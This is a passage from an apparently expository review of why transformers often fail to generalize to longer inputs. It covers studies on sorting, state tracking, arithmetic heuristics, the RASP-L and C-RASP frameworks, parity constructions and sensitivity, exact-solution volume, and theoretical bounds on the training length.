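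The two layers' roles also depend on the gap, the difference between the current number and the next. The first layer alone is often enough for the smallest gaps. At a gap of 1, most two-stage models still found the next number every time with the second attention layer ablated. As the gap grows, the first head shifts its attention away from the unsorted numbers, and the second takes over. In a test on 23 two-stage models, redirecting the first head's direct contribution to the output could change the answer at a gap of 1 but almost never did at a gap of 20. Redirecting the second head nearly always changed it.

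### Why longer lists are harder

Small gaps matter because longer lists are more crowded. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbors in sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1). The table shows how quickly random lists fill up when N is 256. The last two columns give the chance that, for a number in the list, the next integer or the next three integers are also in the list.

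| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Next number up also present | Next three all present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A list of 16 contains about one pair of consecutive numbers on average, so a model that sorts such lists perfectly must handle an isolated pair. But it almost never sees a long run in training. Gatmiry and colleagues found that single-stage models cannot sort a list of entirely consecutive numbers, even a short one, whereas two-stage models can. They also trained models on lists of 32, where a fully consecutive list should appear about once in 10³⁹ examples. The two-stage models still sorted such lists perfectly, while the single-stage models got 89% of the numbers right.

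Attention spreads out on longer inputs in both kinds of model, but by different amounts. Gatmiry and colleagues counted candidates, the tokens that receive more than 0.04 of a head's weight. At the training length, single-stage models had about 3.6 candidates, and each head in the two-stage models had about 1.5. At eight times that length, the first head had 8.7 candidates in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage models. The second head's candidates also increased, to about 6 at 16 times the training length. Because the single-stage solution already has more candidates at the training length, it can tolerate less further spreading.

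The two-stage models trained on 16 numbers were almost perfect on lists of up to 256, the longest the task allows because the numbers in a list are all different. Sorting lists of every allowed length is a weaker achievement than learning an algorithm for lists of any size.

The link between two stages and success on longer lists also depends on having one head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, they obtained models that sorted long lists without needing the second layer. Single-layer models with two heads did too. The two heads might divide the gap sizes between them as two layers do, although the study did not establish this. Language models have many heads per layer, so this failure may not occur in them. With four layers of one head each, the original pattern returned. Models that could run on their first attention layer alone failed on longer lists, and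 those that needed more layers succeeded.

### A small change in the starting weights

A slight change in the scale of the random starting weights is enough to control which solution a model learns. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 models in each of several conditions, on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 128:

| Scale of starting weights, first layer | Scale of starting weights, second layer | Two-stage models |
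|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

They suggest that the layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and so develops useful structure sooner. If the first layer solves the task early, training does little to make the second contribute. This fits the finding that the second head in single-stage models almost never attends to the number the model is about to write.

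Larger networks were more likely to learn the single-stage solution, which fails. With numbers up to 256, every model with vectors of length 32 learned the two-stage solution, and none with vectors of length 80 did. A wider network can probably distinguish the numbers well enough with one layer. Making the task harder made the two-stage solution more common. Nearly all models were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512.

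### Finding the minimum reverses the pattern

When the same kind of network only has to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage models do better on longer lists than two-stage models, which use both layers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained both kinds of model on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Both were accurate at that length, but they failed on different inputs. Two-stage models did badly when many numbers were close to the minimum. Single-stage models handled those lists better but had more trouble with duplicates.

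Duplicates may be difficult because attention weights add up. Suppose the minimum has score a₁, and n copies of the second-smallest number each have score a₂. The softmax denominator is the same for all of them, so the minimum gets more weight than the copies combined only if

exp(a₁) > n · exp(a₂)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

a₁ − a₂ > log n

With one copy, any positive score margin is enough. With 10 copies the margin must exceed 2.3, and with 100 copies it must exceed 4.6. The required margin is the natural logarithm of the number of copies. The same logarithm appears in the theory of dispersion, but here all the competing tokens support the same wrong answer. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the extra layer helps two-stage models make this finer distinction.

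The log n condition therefore describes a weakness of the single-stage models, so it cannot be why they do better on longer lists. The more likely reason is that longer lists have more numbers near the minimum. When a list grows from 16 numbers to 128, the average gap between the two smallest shrinks from about 240 to about 32, but the chance that the second-smallest number has a duplicate is still only about 3%. The weakness of the two-stage models therefore starts to matter much sooner as lists grow.

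On another task, paying out a sum with the largest coins available, models that relied more on the second layer again tended to do better on longer inputs, but the relationship was weaker. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not predict how a solution behaves outside the training distribution. The simpler solution was worse at sorting but better at finding the minimum. To predict which solution will keep working on longer inputs, a researcher has to know which inputs each one gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common as length increases.

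### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A transformer trained on several lengths at once might be expected to find one procedure that covers them all. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* by measuring how much training data models need. Their tasks involve state tracking, which means keeping a running result up to date as new inputs arrive. In the main example, the model adds a series of numbers and reports the remainder after dividing by 5. They define a sharing factor:

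sharing factor = examples needed to learn each length separately, added up / examples needed to learn all the lengths together

If the model uses one procedure for every length, examples of one length help it learn the others, and the factor is well above 1. A factor near 1 suggests that the model learns each length separately. A factor below 1 means that the lengths interfere with each other.

For transformers, the factor was about 1 or lower in every format, and it was lowest, at 0.28, when the model wrote out all the running sums before answering. In that format, a transformer needed about 30 examples to learn sequences of length 10 alone, but about 1,100 to learn all lengths from 2 to 10. Two recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each input, had factors well above 1 when they were trained on final answers only or gave a running result after each input. They lost this advantage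 when they had to write out all the running sums at the end, probably because they could not store the whole input.

The transformers also scored close to chance at twice the training length, but this result is harder to interpret. They followed GPT-2 in using a learned absolute position code, so the longer inputs contained untrained positions. The sharing factor does not have this problem because it comes only from lengths seen in training. Versions with rotary encodings gave similar factors. Still, the factor is indirect evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not look for separate circuits inside the models, and a mixture of lengths might need more data simply because it is harder to optimize.

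In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a set of objects through 100 rearrangements, then examined their internal workings. Every model they examined closely used one of two mechanisms. Some merged neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then merged the results, much like the shortcuts Liu and colleagues had described. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, then used a similar merging process to find the right one among the rest. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model processed the rearrangements one at a time.

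Models using either mechanism were nearly perfect up to about the training length, then their accuracy fell steeply. Models that only merged tended to stay accurate on longer inputs. A shortage of layers cannot explain the drop, at least in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model used for most of the tests. It has 12 layers, enough for 12 rounds of merging. Each round doubles the length covered, so 12 rounds could cover 4,096 rearrangements. The trained models had the outline of a method that works far beyond length 100, but they implemented it in a way that did not work at those lengths.

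A network can also reuse the same layers for as many rounds as the input requires. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) finds that this can make state tracking work on substantially longer inputs, and that enlarging an ordinary transformer gives no comparable gain. But the improvement depends on how the inputs represent the operations, and accuracy still approaches chance on much longer sequences.

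### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained on one artificial task, but language models trained on ordinary text also seem to lack a general procedure for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four open models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama's performance on these prompts. In each of the circuit's later MLP layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to do the arithmetic.

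Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules, which they collectively call a "bag of heuristics". One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as an even first number. The model can reach the answer only by combining several rules. For instance, a rule for the range 150 to 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 together leave only 158, 168 and 178.

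Ablation supports this account. Removing the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Prompts that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from having too few rules. But together, the neurons on the failed prompts gave the correct answer slightly less support.

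A rule about answers between 150 and 180 does not help add ten-digit numbers, so a collection of such rules should fail on longer sums. The study did not test this, because it used only numbers that fit in a single token, up to 1,000 in Llama 3. Models that process numbers digit by digit may work differently. Nikankin and colleagues also defined the types of rule by inspecting neurons manually, so their list could miss a general pattern they did not recognize.

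A follow-up, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), supplies some of the missing evidence from a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A simple classifier could read the last digit of each addend from the model's internal state but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Even after the model's internal representation of numbers improved, its accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits. The paper concludes that limited training can produce orderly representations of numbers without producing a rule for addition that works beyond the training range.

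### Can training select the general solution?

If training can find a general solution, better training might find it reliably. The sorting experiment is the clearest support for this reply, since a small change in the starting weights made every model two-stage. Early training tasks can also influence which mechanism a model learns. Li and colleagues first trained some models only to predict whether the number of swaps was odd or even, and these models later used the mechanism that starts with that step. Training models first to predict the next item in artificial documents instead led them to the mechanism that usually stays accurate at greater lengths.

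This kind of steering works only if the researcher already knows which solution to aim for. The two-stage solution is better for sorting but worse for finding the minimum, and both solutions look perfect on the training data. To choose between them, the researcher would have to train models of each kind and test them on longer inputs, or understand them well enough to predict where they fail.

More varied training data is a less delicate remedy, but only a partial one. When Liu and colleagues included both sparse and dense strings in the flip-flop training data, 6 of 25 models made no detectable errors. This worked by adding the difficult strings to the training distribution, which required knowing which strings were difficult.

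Varying the training length has helped recurrent networks more than transformers. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained both kinds of model to compute remainders modulo 5. One recurrent network trained on sequences of a single length scored near chance at twice that length, but it scored perfectly after training on mixed lengths. The transformers scored near chance with either kind of training.

Training on longer inputs can also replace one weakness with another. Unlike those trained on shorter lists, single-stage sorting models trained on lists of 64 numbers could sort fully consecutive numbers. But longer lists contain fewer large gaps between numbers, and the largest gap a model could handle shrank as its training lists grew. Two-stage models trained on lists of fewer than 16 numbers varied widely on longer lists and were never perfect, while all those trained on lists of 16 or more sorted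 the longest lists almost without error.

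## Does a short program predict success on longer inputs?

On view four, training can miss a general algorithm even when the network could represent one. According to a line of research that began in 2023, a theory of what transformers can represent can still help predict what they learn. The claim is that transformers tend to learn a general algorithm if it is short when written in a language suited to their architecture.

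### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues made this argument with a language called RASP-L. Each line of a RASP-L program either changes every position separately, as an MLP does, or collects information from earlier positions, as an attention head does. Programs cannot loop or branch. Each line compiles into at most one transformer layer, so a shallow transformer can run a short program.

They conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to length-generalize under three conditions:

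- **Realizability.** A single transformer can perform the task at every input length.
- **Simplicity.** Someone can write the solution in RASP-L.
- **Diversity.** No shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but gives wrong answers elsewhere.

The third condition accounts for the shortcuts described in view four. If the task is majority but every training string starts with its more common letter, a program that reports the first letter is shorter than one that computes the majority. The conjecture then gives no reason to expect success on other strings.

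In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, the test inputs were 10 tokens longer than the training inputs. Models generalized well on the tasks for which they had found a short program and poorly on the others. Zhou and colleagues offered the conjecture as a way to predict behavior and did not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program. Because RASP-L had no complete formal definition, researchers could report that they had failed to find a program for a task, but they could not prove that none existed.

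### A learner that must eventually succeed

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a version of C-RASP, the counting language from view one, and proved a theorem about an idealized learner. For each context length n, the learner does the following:

1. It considers every transformer that gives the right output on all inputs of length up to n/2.
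2. It assigns each of these a complexity score, called a regularizer.
3. It picks one whose score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

The regularizer adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits per parameter, the sizes of the weights and a few similar quantities. It also includes a penalty for attention that depends on position alone:

penalty = sum over all layers, heads and positions j of (position-only score between positions 1 and j)²

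The theorem assumes that these scores depend only on distance, so measuring them from position 1 is enough. The penalty discourages a head from attending to a token just because it is, say, 70 places back, a distance that may not occur in training.

The theorem covers tasks that a transformer can perform using only periodic position information, such as whether a position is even, and local position information, such as which token came just before. For any such task there is a length N₀ such that, whenever n exceeds N₀, the learner's choice after training on inputs up to length n/2 is correct on all inputs up to length n. Every task with a C-RASP program that uses only these two kinds of information qualifies. If the program needs no position information, the guarantee also holds for NoPE.

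The proof works by elimination. For these tasks, the regularizer stays below a fixed limit, which leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input of finite length, and the learner can no longer choose it once the training lengths include that input. Because there are finitely many wrong algorithms, only correct ones remain once the training inputs are long enough.

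For tasks outside the class, the chosen transformers must become more and more complex as n grows. They could still generalize to twice the training length, but they must fail if the test inputs are long enough relative to the training inputs. Huang and colleagues use a communication argument to show that copying and addition are outside the class. If the input is cut into two halves of length N, then for any task in the class, a number of bits proportional to log N is enough to convey what processing the second half requires from the first. Copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N of them. The same is true of addition, because adding zero to a number copies it.

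The theorem's learner has complete information about the short inputs and finds a nearly optimal solution, whereas gradient descent works from samples and may stop far from an optimal one. Ordinary training also lacks this regularizer, although Huang and colleagues argue that the random starting weights of wide networks already keep the position penalty small. The theorem does not give a practical estimate of N₀. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether it predicts anything about real models.

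### Twenty-five tasks

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages from an earlier benchmark. The table shows results for a selection of these, from models with learned absolute positions. During training, each input started at a random position, so every position vector received some training.

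| Task | C-RASP program | Lengths 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 2 or 26 letters | yes | succeeded |
| Sorting different numbers | yes | succeeded |
| (ab)* | yes | succeeded |
| One type of bracket, depth 2, 3, 4 or 12 | yes | succeeded |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | yes, with periodic positions | succeeded |
| Even number of letters, all a's | yes, with periodic positions | succeeded |
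| No three 0s in a row | yes, with local positions | succeeded |
| Copying without repeated tokens | yes, with local positions | succeeded |
| Copying with repeated tokens | none exists | failed |
| The last letter other than e is b | none exists | failed |
| Parity | none exists | failed |
| Addition | none exists | failed |

Models generalized to longer inputs on the 13 of 17 languages that have a program and failed on the other 4. Models without positional encodings (NoPE) also succeeded on every language with a program that uses no position information.

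The two copying tasks need different programs. If no token repeats, an induction circuit is enough. With repeats, several earlier tokens can match the current one, so the model would have to know its exact place in the string.

Older ways of ranking difficulty do not predict these results. The models failed on addition and copying, which are in the circuit class AC0, but succeeded on majority, which is not. Dot-depth is a standard measure of complexity for formal languages. Brackets of depth 12 have a much higher dot-depth than the language in which the last letter other than e must be b, yet the models handled the brackets and failed on the simpler language. That language is a small version of the flip-flop task, on which Liu and colleagues also found that transformers made errors.

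For each task, Huang and colleagues searched over model sizes and learning rates, chose the setting that did best at lengths 51 to 100, and usually averaged five runs that were perfect at the training lengths. This selection favored success on every task, and only lengths 101 to 150 played no part in it. But even the best settings failed on the tasks without a short program, so the selection cannot explain why tasks with one did better.

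Sorting shows how strongly success on longer inputs can depend on the training data. Huang and colleagues' NoPE model, with just one layer and one head, sorted lists of up to 150 numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues' models that could sort using only their first attention layer, also with one head, failed on longer lists. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues trained on more crowded lists, with up to 50 of 150 possible numbers. In a random list of that size, the next three integers after a given number are all present about 3% of the time, compared with 0.02% when a list has 16 numbers out of 256. The task and its short program are the same in both studies, but only the more crowded lists regularly include the runs of consecutive numbers that expose a poor solution, as the original conjecture's diversity condition requires.

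### A smaller class and a longer test

Li and Cotterell placed the boundary at LTL[P], the class from view one, which contains neither (ab)* nor any of the bracket languages in the table above. They trained five-layer NoPE models on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with 15 runs per language.

| Language | In LTL[P] | Best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter is b | yes | 100% | 99.4% |
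| Contains an a | yes | 100% | 88.8% |
| Contains an a with a b somewhere after it | yes | 100% | 98.3% |
| Contains "ab" | no | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| Last letter is b | no | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| (ab)* | no | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| Brackets up to depth 2 | no | 83.4% | 64.2% |
| Some a's, then equally many b's | no | 83.3% | 53.6% |
| Parity | no | 52.1% | 50.6% |

An LSTM reached 100% in its best run on every language, so the training data contained enough information.

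Two further languages are mirror images. In the first, x must not occur before the first a, and y must not occur after it. The second applies the same rule to the last a. A model can identify the first a as soon as it occurs, but any later a can change which one is last. Only the first language is in LTL[P]. The best runs scored 100% on it and 90.0% on the second. Li and Cotterell also trained models to predict the next letter in both languages and examined the models' internal vectors. For the first-a language, a linear classifier could identify the automaton's current state from these vectors. For the last-a language, the vectors for different states overlapped, and even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them perfectly.

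The two studies therefore disagree about (ab)* and shallow brackets, and position codes cannot be the reason, because NoPE models succeeded on these languages in one study and failed in the other. Several other things differed:

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and Cotterell |
|---|---|---|
| Longest test input, relative to training | 3 times | 12.5 times |
| What the model predicts | Which letters may come next, at every step | Yes or no, once at the end |
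| Standard for success | High average over several runs | 100% in at least one run |

Differences in test length could explain much of the disagreement. Li and Cotterell report only averages over all test lengths. If their best (ab)* model made no mistakes up to length 150, it would need only about 84% accuracy on longer strings to average 87.7%. So the same model might pass one test and fail the other. Li and Cotterell give the same explanation for a related conflict between their result on equal numbers of a's and b's and an earlier report that transformers can recognize equal numbers of a's, b's and c's.

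A plausible reason for the decline is that errors are harder to detect in longer strings. Li and Cotterell made their incorrect bracket strings by flipping one letter of a correct string, so the two counts differ by 2 instead of 0. A head that averages +1s and −1s then returns 2/n or −2/n instead of 0, where n is the string's length. The change is 0.05 at 40 letters and 0.004 at 500. Training on short strings does not require the later layers to detect such a small change, though float32 can easily represent it.

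At up to three times the training length, C-RASP is the better predictor, because LTL[P] wrongly excludes the bracket languages. At up to 12.5 times, LTL[P] correctly separates the languages on which at least one run was perfect from the rest. It doesn't predict accuracy on the rest, which ranges from chance on parity to 90%. The "last letter" result is not evidence against C-RASP, even though a C-RASP program can check the last letter in one line. A C-RASP program outputs its answer at the last letter itself, whereas Li and Cotterell's models answered at an end marker and had to look back to the last letter.

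### A transformer built by hand for parity

Parity is outside both classes, and models in both studies failed on longer strings. But Huang and colleagues did find four-layer models with learned positions that were perfect on parity up to length 50, and Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer by hand that computes parity at every length.

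Their input is a string of 0s and 1s with k 1s. A special token at position 0 will hold the answer, and n is the total number of tokens, including that one. Each token's position code contains i/n and a value that alternates between +1 and −1. The transformer has two layers:

1. A head in the first layer attends evenly to all tokens and returns k/n, the share of 1s.
2. The first MLP compares k/n with each token's i/n. It writes 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else. This happens whether the token at position k is a 0 or a 1.
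3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even positions. Each averages the marks, and the network subtracts the second average from the first.
4. If the result is positive, position k is odd, so the number of 1s is odd.

The construction turns a question about a count into a question about a place in the string. For even n, the deciding value is

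s = ± 2 · tanh(c)/n²

with a plus sign if k is odd and a minus sign if it is even. The constant c sets how strongly the heads in the second layer prefer one kind of position. The output layer converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). With c = 1 and an odd number of 1s, this gives:

| Tokens | Deciding value s | Probability of "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0152 | 0.5038 |
| 100 | 0.000152 | 0.500038 |
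| 1,000 | 0.00000152 | 0.50000038 |

Chiang and Cholak ran the construction on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and every answer was correct. But the model gives the correct answer a probability only slightly above 0.5. In bfloat16, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.5039, so the probability at 100 tokens would round to exactly 0.5. In float32, the probability is still distinguishable from 0.5 at 1,000 tokens.

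Low confidence also matters for training, which minimizes cross-entropy. This measure of error is 0 bits for a fully confident correct answer and 1 bit for a coin flip. At 100 tokens, this perfect solution has a cross-entropy of about 0.9999 bits, almost the same as guessing. Larger output weights would raise the confidence at any given length, but no fixed weights keep it high at all lengths.

Layer normalization can remove this problem in theory by dividing a vector by its standard deviation, which can magnify a tiny s to full size at any length. Real implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and the cross-entropy then still rises with length. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity in the ordinary way, the models did not learn it. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another construction, with three layers. The remaining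 question is why training does not find these solutions.

### Narrow solutions for sensitive functions

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, answer this question using average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of letters in a string that would change the function's output if flipped alone, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, roughly √n for majority and 1 for returning the first letter.

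They first show that a transformer needs either large weights or strong magnification by layer normalization to compute a sensitive function. If the weights are fixed, the magnification needed for parity grows without limit as inputs get longer. Majority requires such growth on nearly tied strings but not on the average string.

Their main theorem concerns what happens when someone changes the parameters slightly. They define sharpness as

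sharpness = average of (output after the change − output before)²

where the average covers all inputs of length n and all directions in which to shift the parameters by a small fixed distance. Suppose the model answers +1 or −1. For sufficiently wide networks, as n grows and the shift then shrinks toward zero, the sharpness stays at or above

average sensitivity / n − a term that shrinks exponentially with width

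For parity, the first term is 1. Replacing every answer with 0, halfway between yes and no, produces a sharpness of 1. So any shift, however small, ruins the parity solution on long enough inputs. For majority and the first letter, the first term goes to zero, so the theorem does not imply that their solutions are fragile in this way.

A parity solution is therefore an isolated point in parameter space, surrounded by models that compute much less sensitive functions, which makes it hard to reach by training. This isolation also explains why a model can be perfect on short strings and fail on long ones, since a parameter error that is harmless at 40 letters may cause errors at 400. To check this, Hahn and Rofin trained models at increasing lengths and found that the solutions for parity became steeper as length grew, while those for majority changed little.

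In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthen the argument by looking at individual strings instead of the average. They prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely computes a function with some low-sensitivity strings. Parity has none, and they conclude that functions like it are unlearnable.

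Sensitivity does not explain every failure. In one language, a string is valid if its last letter other than e is b. Changing a letter before that one does not affect the answer, so in a typical string only a few letters near the end matter. Average sensitivity is therefore low at every length, yet models still failed to generalize to longer inputs. C-RASP correctly predicts failure on both this language and parity.

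### Retrieving the k-th token

In another task with low sensitivity, the model receives a string of bits followed by a number k and must return the k-th bit. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with strings of up to 51 bits. Although the architecture can represent an exact solution at every length, accuracy at 511 bits averaged 60% over 20 runs, where guessing would give 50%.

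The model gives position j the code (j, j²). To pick out position k, a head can use the score −(j − k)², which is highest at j = k. Expanding it gives

−(j − k)² = 2kj − j² − k²

The last term is the same for every j, so softmax ignores it. The head therefore needs a coefficient on j that grows in proportion to k, and a coefficient on j² that does not depend on k at all. Training has to find weights that satisfy both requirements. Zhu and Chiang write the actual score as

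score of position j = (ak + b) · (rj + sj² + c)

where a, b, r, s and c are learned vectors and the dot in the middle is a dot product. The score of a position Δ places after k, minus the score of position k itself, is then

Δ · (2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ² · (χk + δ)

with χ = a·s, ℓ = 2b·s + a·r, φ = b·r and δ = b·s. This difference must be negative for every Δ other than zero. The exact solution above has χ, ℓ and φ equal to zero and δ below zero. In a trained model, χ and ℓ will be slightly off. The formula multiplies the error in χ by k² and the error in ℓ by k, so both do more damage at later positions.

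Suppose that δ is −1, ℓ and φ are zero, and χ is 0.0001 instead of zero. At k = 50, the position after the correct one scores about 0.5 lower, and the head still gives position 50 the highest score. At k = 400, the position after the correct one scores about 31 higher, and the highest score goes to a position about 17 places too late. An error of one part in ten thousand is harmless on the training inputs but makes the model retrieve the wrong bit on longer ones.

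Zhu and Chiang looked for this pattern in 100 trained models. Those with smaller errors in χ and ℓ, adjusted for training length, did better on longer inputs (rank correlations of −0.66 and −0.52). The models used 64-bit arithmetic and multiplied attention scores by log n, so rounding and diluted attention probably didn't cause the failures. These models had roughly the right algorithm, but its parameters were accurate enough only for the training lengths.

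### How much of parameter space solves a task

Zhu and Chiang turn this into a general measure, the exact-solution volume. If every parameter can range between −B and B, the volume at length n is the fraction of parameter settings that give the right answer on every input of length n. This is also the chance that a uniformly random setting does so.

For the k-th token, χ must be within about 1/n² of zero and ℓ within about 1/n. The other parameters can vary over ranges that do not shrink with length, so the volume is proportional to 1/n³. For the first token, k is always 1, so the errors are never magnified and the volume stays constant. For majority, the model must place a boundary between two counts that differ by one, and the gap between their averages shrinks as n grows. For parity, the answer flips with every additional 1, but a one-layer model with a fixed number of MLP units can produce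 only a limited number of flips, so the volume is exactly zero once the input is long enough. This does not conflict with Chiang and Cholak's construction, which has two layers.

| Task | Volume at length n | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| First token | constant | 100% |
| Majority | 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| k-th token | 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| k-th token, modified model | 1/n | 85.1% |

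The modified model in the last row removes the error that grows with k². That error arises because the vector ak, which grows with k, multiplies sj². In that product only, Zhu and Chiang replace ak with

ak / √(1 + |ak|²)

whose length can never exceed 1. The worst remaining error grows only in proportion to k. Just one quantity still has to lie within a range that shrinks as 1/n, and the change adds no parameters. With the same starting weights and training data, average accuracy at 511 bits rose from 60% to 85%. The benefit depended on the training length. When training stopped at 11 bits, the modified model reached only 63% at 111, against 57% for the original.

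These results are evidence against judging a task only by whether a transformer can represent a solution, since the original model could represent an exact one and still scored close to chance. They fit the narrower class of Huang and colleagues better. If k is written in digits, their communication argument puts this task outside the class, because k comes after the bits and could refer to any of them. But the class does not explain why the modified model does so well, or why it slightly outscores a model trained on majority, which is inside the class. The modified model's position codes, j and j², fall outside the setting of Huang and colleagues' theorem, so a prediction based on C-RASP may not carry over when the position code changes.

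Volume is also an incomplete predictor. With a sinusoidal position code, the volume for majority shrinks as 1/(n³ log n), faster than any other positive volume in the study, yet accuracy at ten times the training length was 87.5%, slightly higher than without a position code. Measuring volume assumes that all parameter settings are equally likely, but training starts from a particular distribution of weights and follows the gradient. The calculations also cover only one-layer, one-head models.

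## How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough, but it gives no way to calculate how long that is. Testing has the same problem, because a model that agrees with a correct algorithm on every input up to length 1,000 might still disagree with it at length 1,001. Whether a finite test can rule this out depends on how complicated the model and the algorithm may be.

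### When a finite test is enough

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the length complexity of a class of programs. For programs of size at most c, it is the smallest length N such that any two programs that agree on all inputs up to length N also agree on all longer inputs.

Finite automata are a simple case. One two-state automaton accepts a string if it has an odd number of a's, and another accepts it if it contains an a. They agree on the empty string, "a" and "b", but differ on "aa". If two-state automata over the letters a and b agree on all seven strings of up to two letters, they agree on every string. For automata with up to c states, agreement on all strings of up to 2c − 2 letters guarantees the same.

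We can prove this by grouping the states of both automata, with two states in the same group if they lead to the same answers on all remaining strings of up to k letters. At k = 0 there are at most two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each time k increases by one, either a group splits or no group will ever split again. The two automata have at most 2c states between them, so the splitting must stop by k = 2c − 2.

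The limit on size is necessary. An automaton that accepts strings with exactly one a needs three states, and it agrees with the odd-number automaton on all seven short strings. The two first differ on "aaa", so a tester who doesn't know how many states a model has can't tell from those seven strings which of the two it computes.

Chen and colleagues study a learner that picks the simplest program that fits all the training data. They prove that no other learner can guarantee success with shorter training inputs than this one needs. When the inputs are shorter than the length complexity, two different programs fit the same data, and any learner will be wrong about one of them.

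A sufficient length always exists, because there are only finitely many programs of a given size and so finitely many pairs to distinguish. But an algorithm can compute a bound on that length only if an algorithm can also decide whether any two programs are equivalent, since one could use the bound to decide equivalence by running both programs on every string up to that length and comparing the results. Conversely, given a way to decide equivalence, one can compute a bound by listing all pairs of programs of a given size, discarding the equivalent pairs and searching for the shortest string on which each remaining pair disagrees. No algorithm decides equivalence for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as program syntax, so no algorithm can compute a bound for them.

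### Bounds for simple counting programs

For C-RASP, Chen and colleagues begin with one-layer programs that accept a string of n bits if

a · (number of 1s) − b · n − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Majority is the case a = 2, b = 1, d = 0. Inputs of length proportional to T² are enough to identify such a program. Two programs can compare the share of 1s with thresholds that differ by as little as 1/T². On a string of about T² bits, that difference amounts to one whole bit, so some string falls between the thresholds.

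Their two-layer programs have K heads, each of which checks at every position whether the share of 1s so far exceeds some fraction. The second layer counts the positions where each head's condition holds and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of n. The sufficient length is now T raised to a power proportional to K. Even if that power were K itself, the sufficient length for 10 heads with T = 10 would be 10 billion bits. Chen and colleagues have not proved that such lengths are necessary, but their best guess is that a length close to T to the power K is needed.

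### Two layers can encode polynomial equations

These two-layer programs are a restricted kind of C-RASP program. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that for general C-RASP programs with two or more layers, the training length needed in the worst case grows faster with program size than any computable function, so no computable bound exists. The same is true of transformers whose precision grows inside attention, because C-RASP describes them exactly, layer for layer.

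The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that there is no such algorithm. For any equation, the following steps produce a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution, and none if it doesn't:

1. Break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z.
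2. Represent the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs. To check an addition, the program tests whether #x + #y = #z.
3. To check a multiplication, accept only strings with a certain pattern. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is "xxzzyZZYzzyZZYzzyZZY", which has two x's, three y's and six z's. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, the z's and Z's must be equal. Each block therefore has as many z's as there are x's.
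4. Join the strings for all the small equations with separators, and check that each variable has the same value throughout.

The capital letters are needed because C-RASP always counts from the start of the string and can't reset a count. Each run of Z's cancels the z's before it, so the next block's count starts from zero.

If an algorithm could compute a sufficient length for programs of this size, we could run the program on every string up to that length and compare it with a program that rejects everything. If the two agreed, the equation would have no solution. This procedure would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

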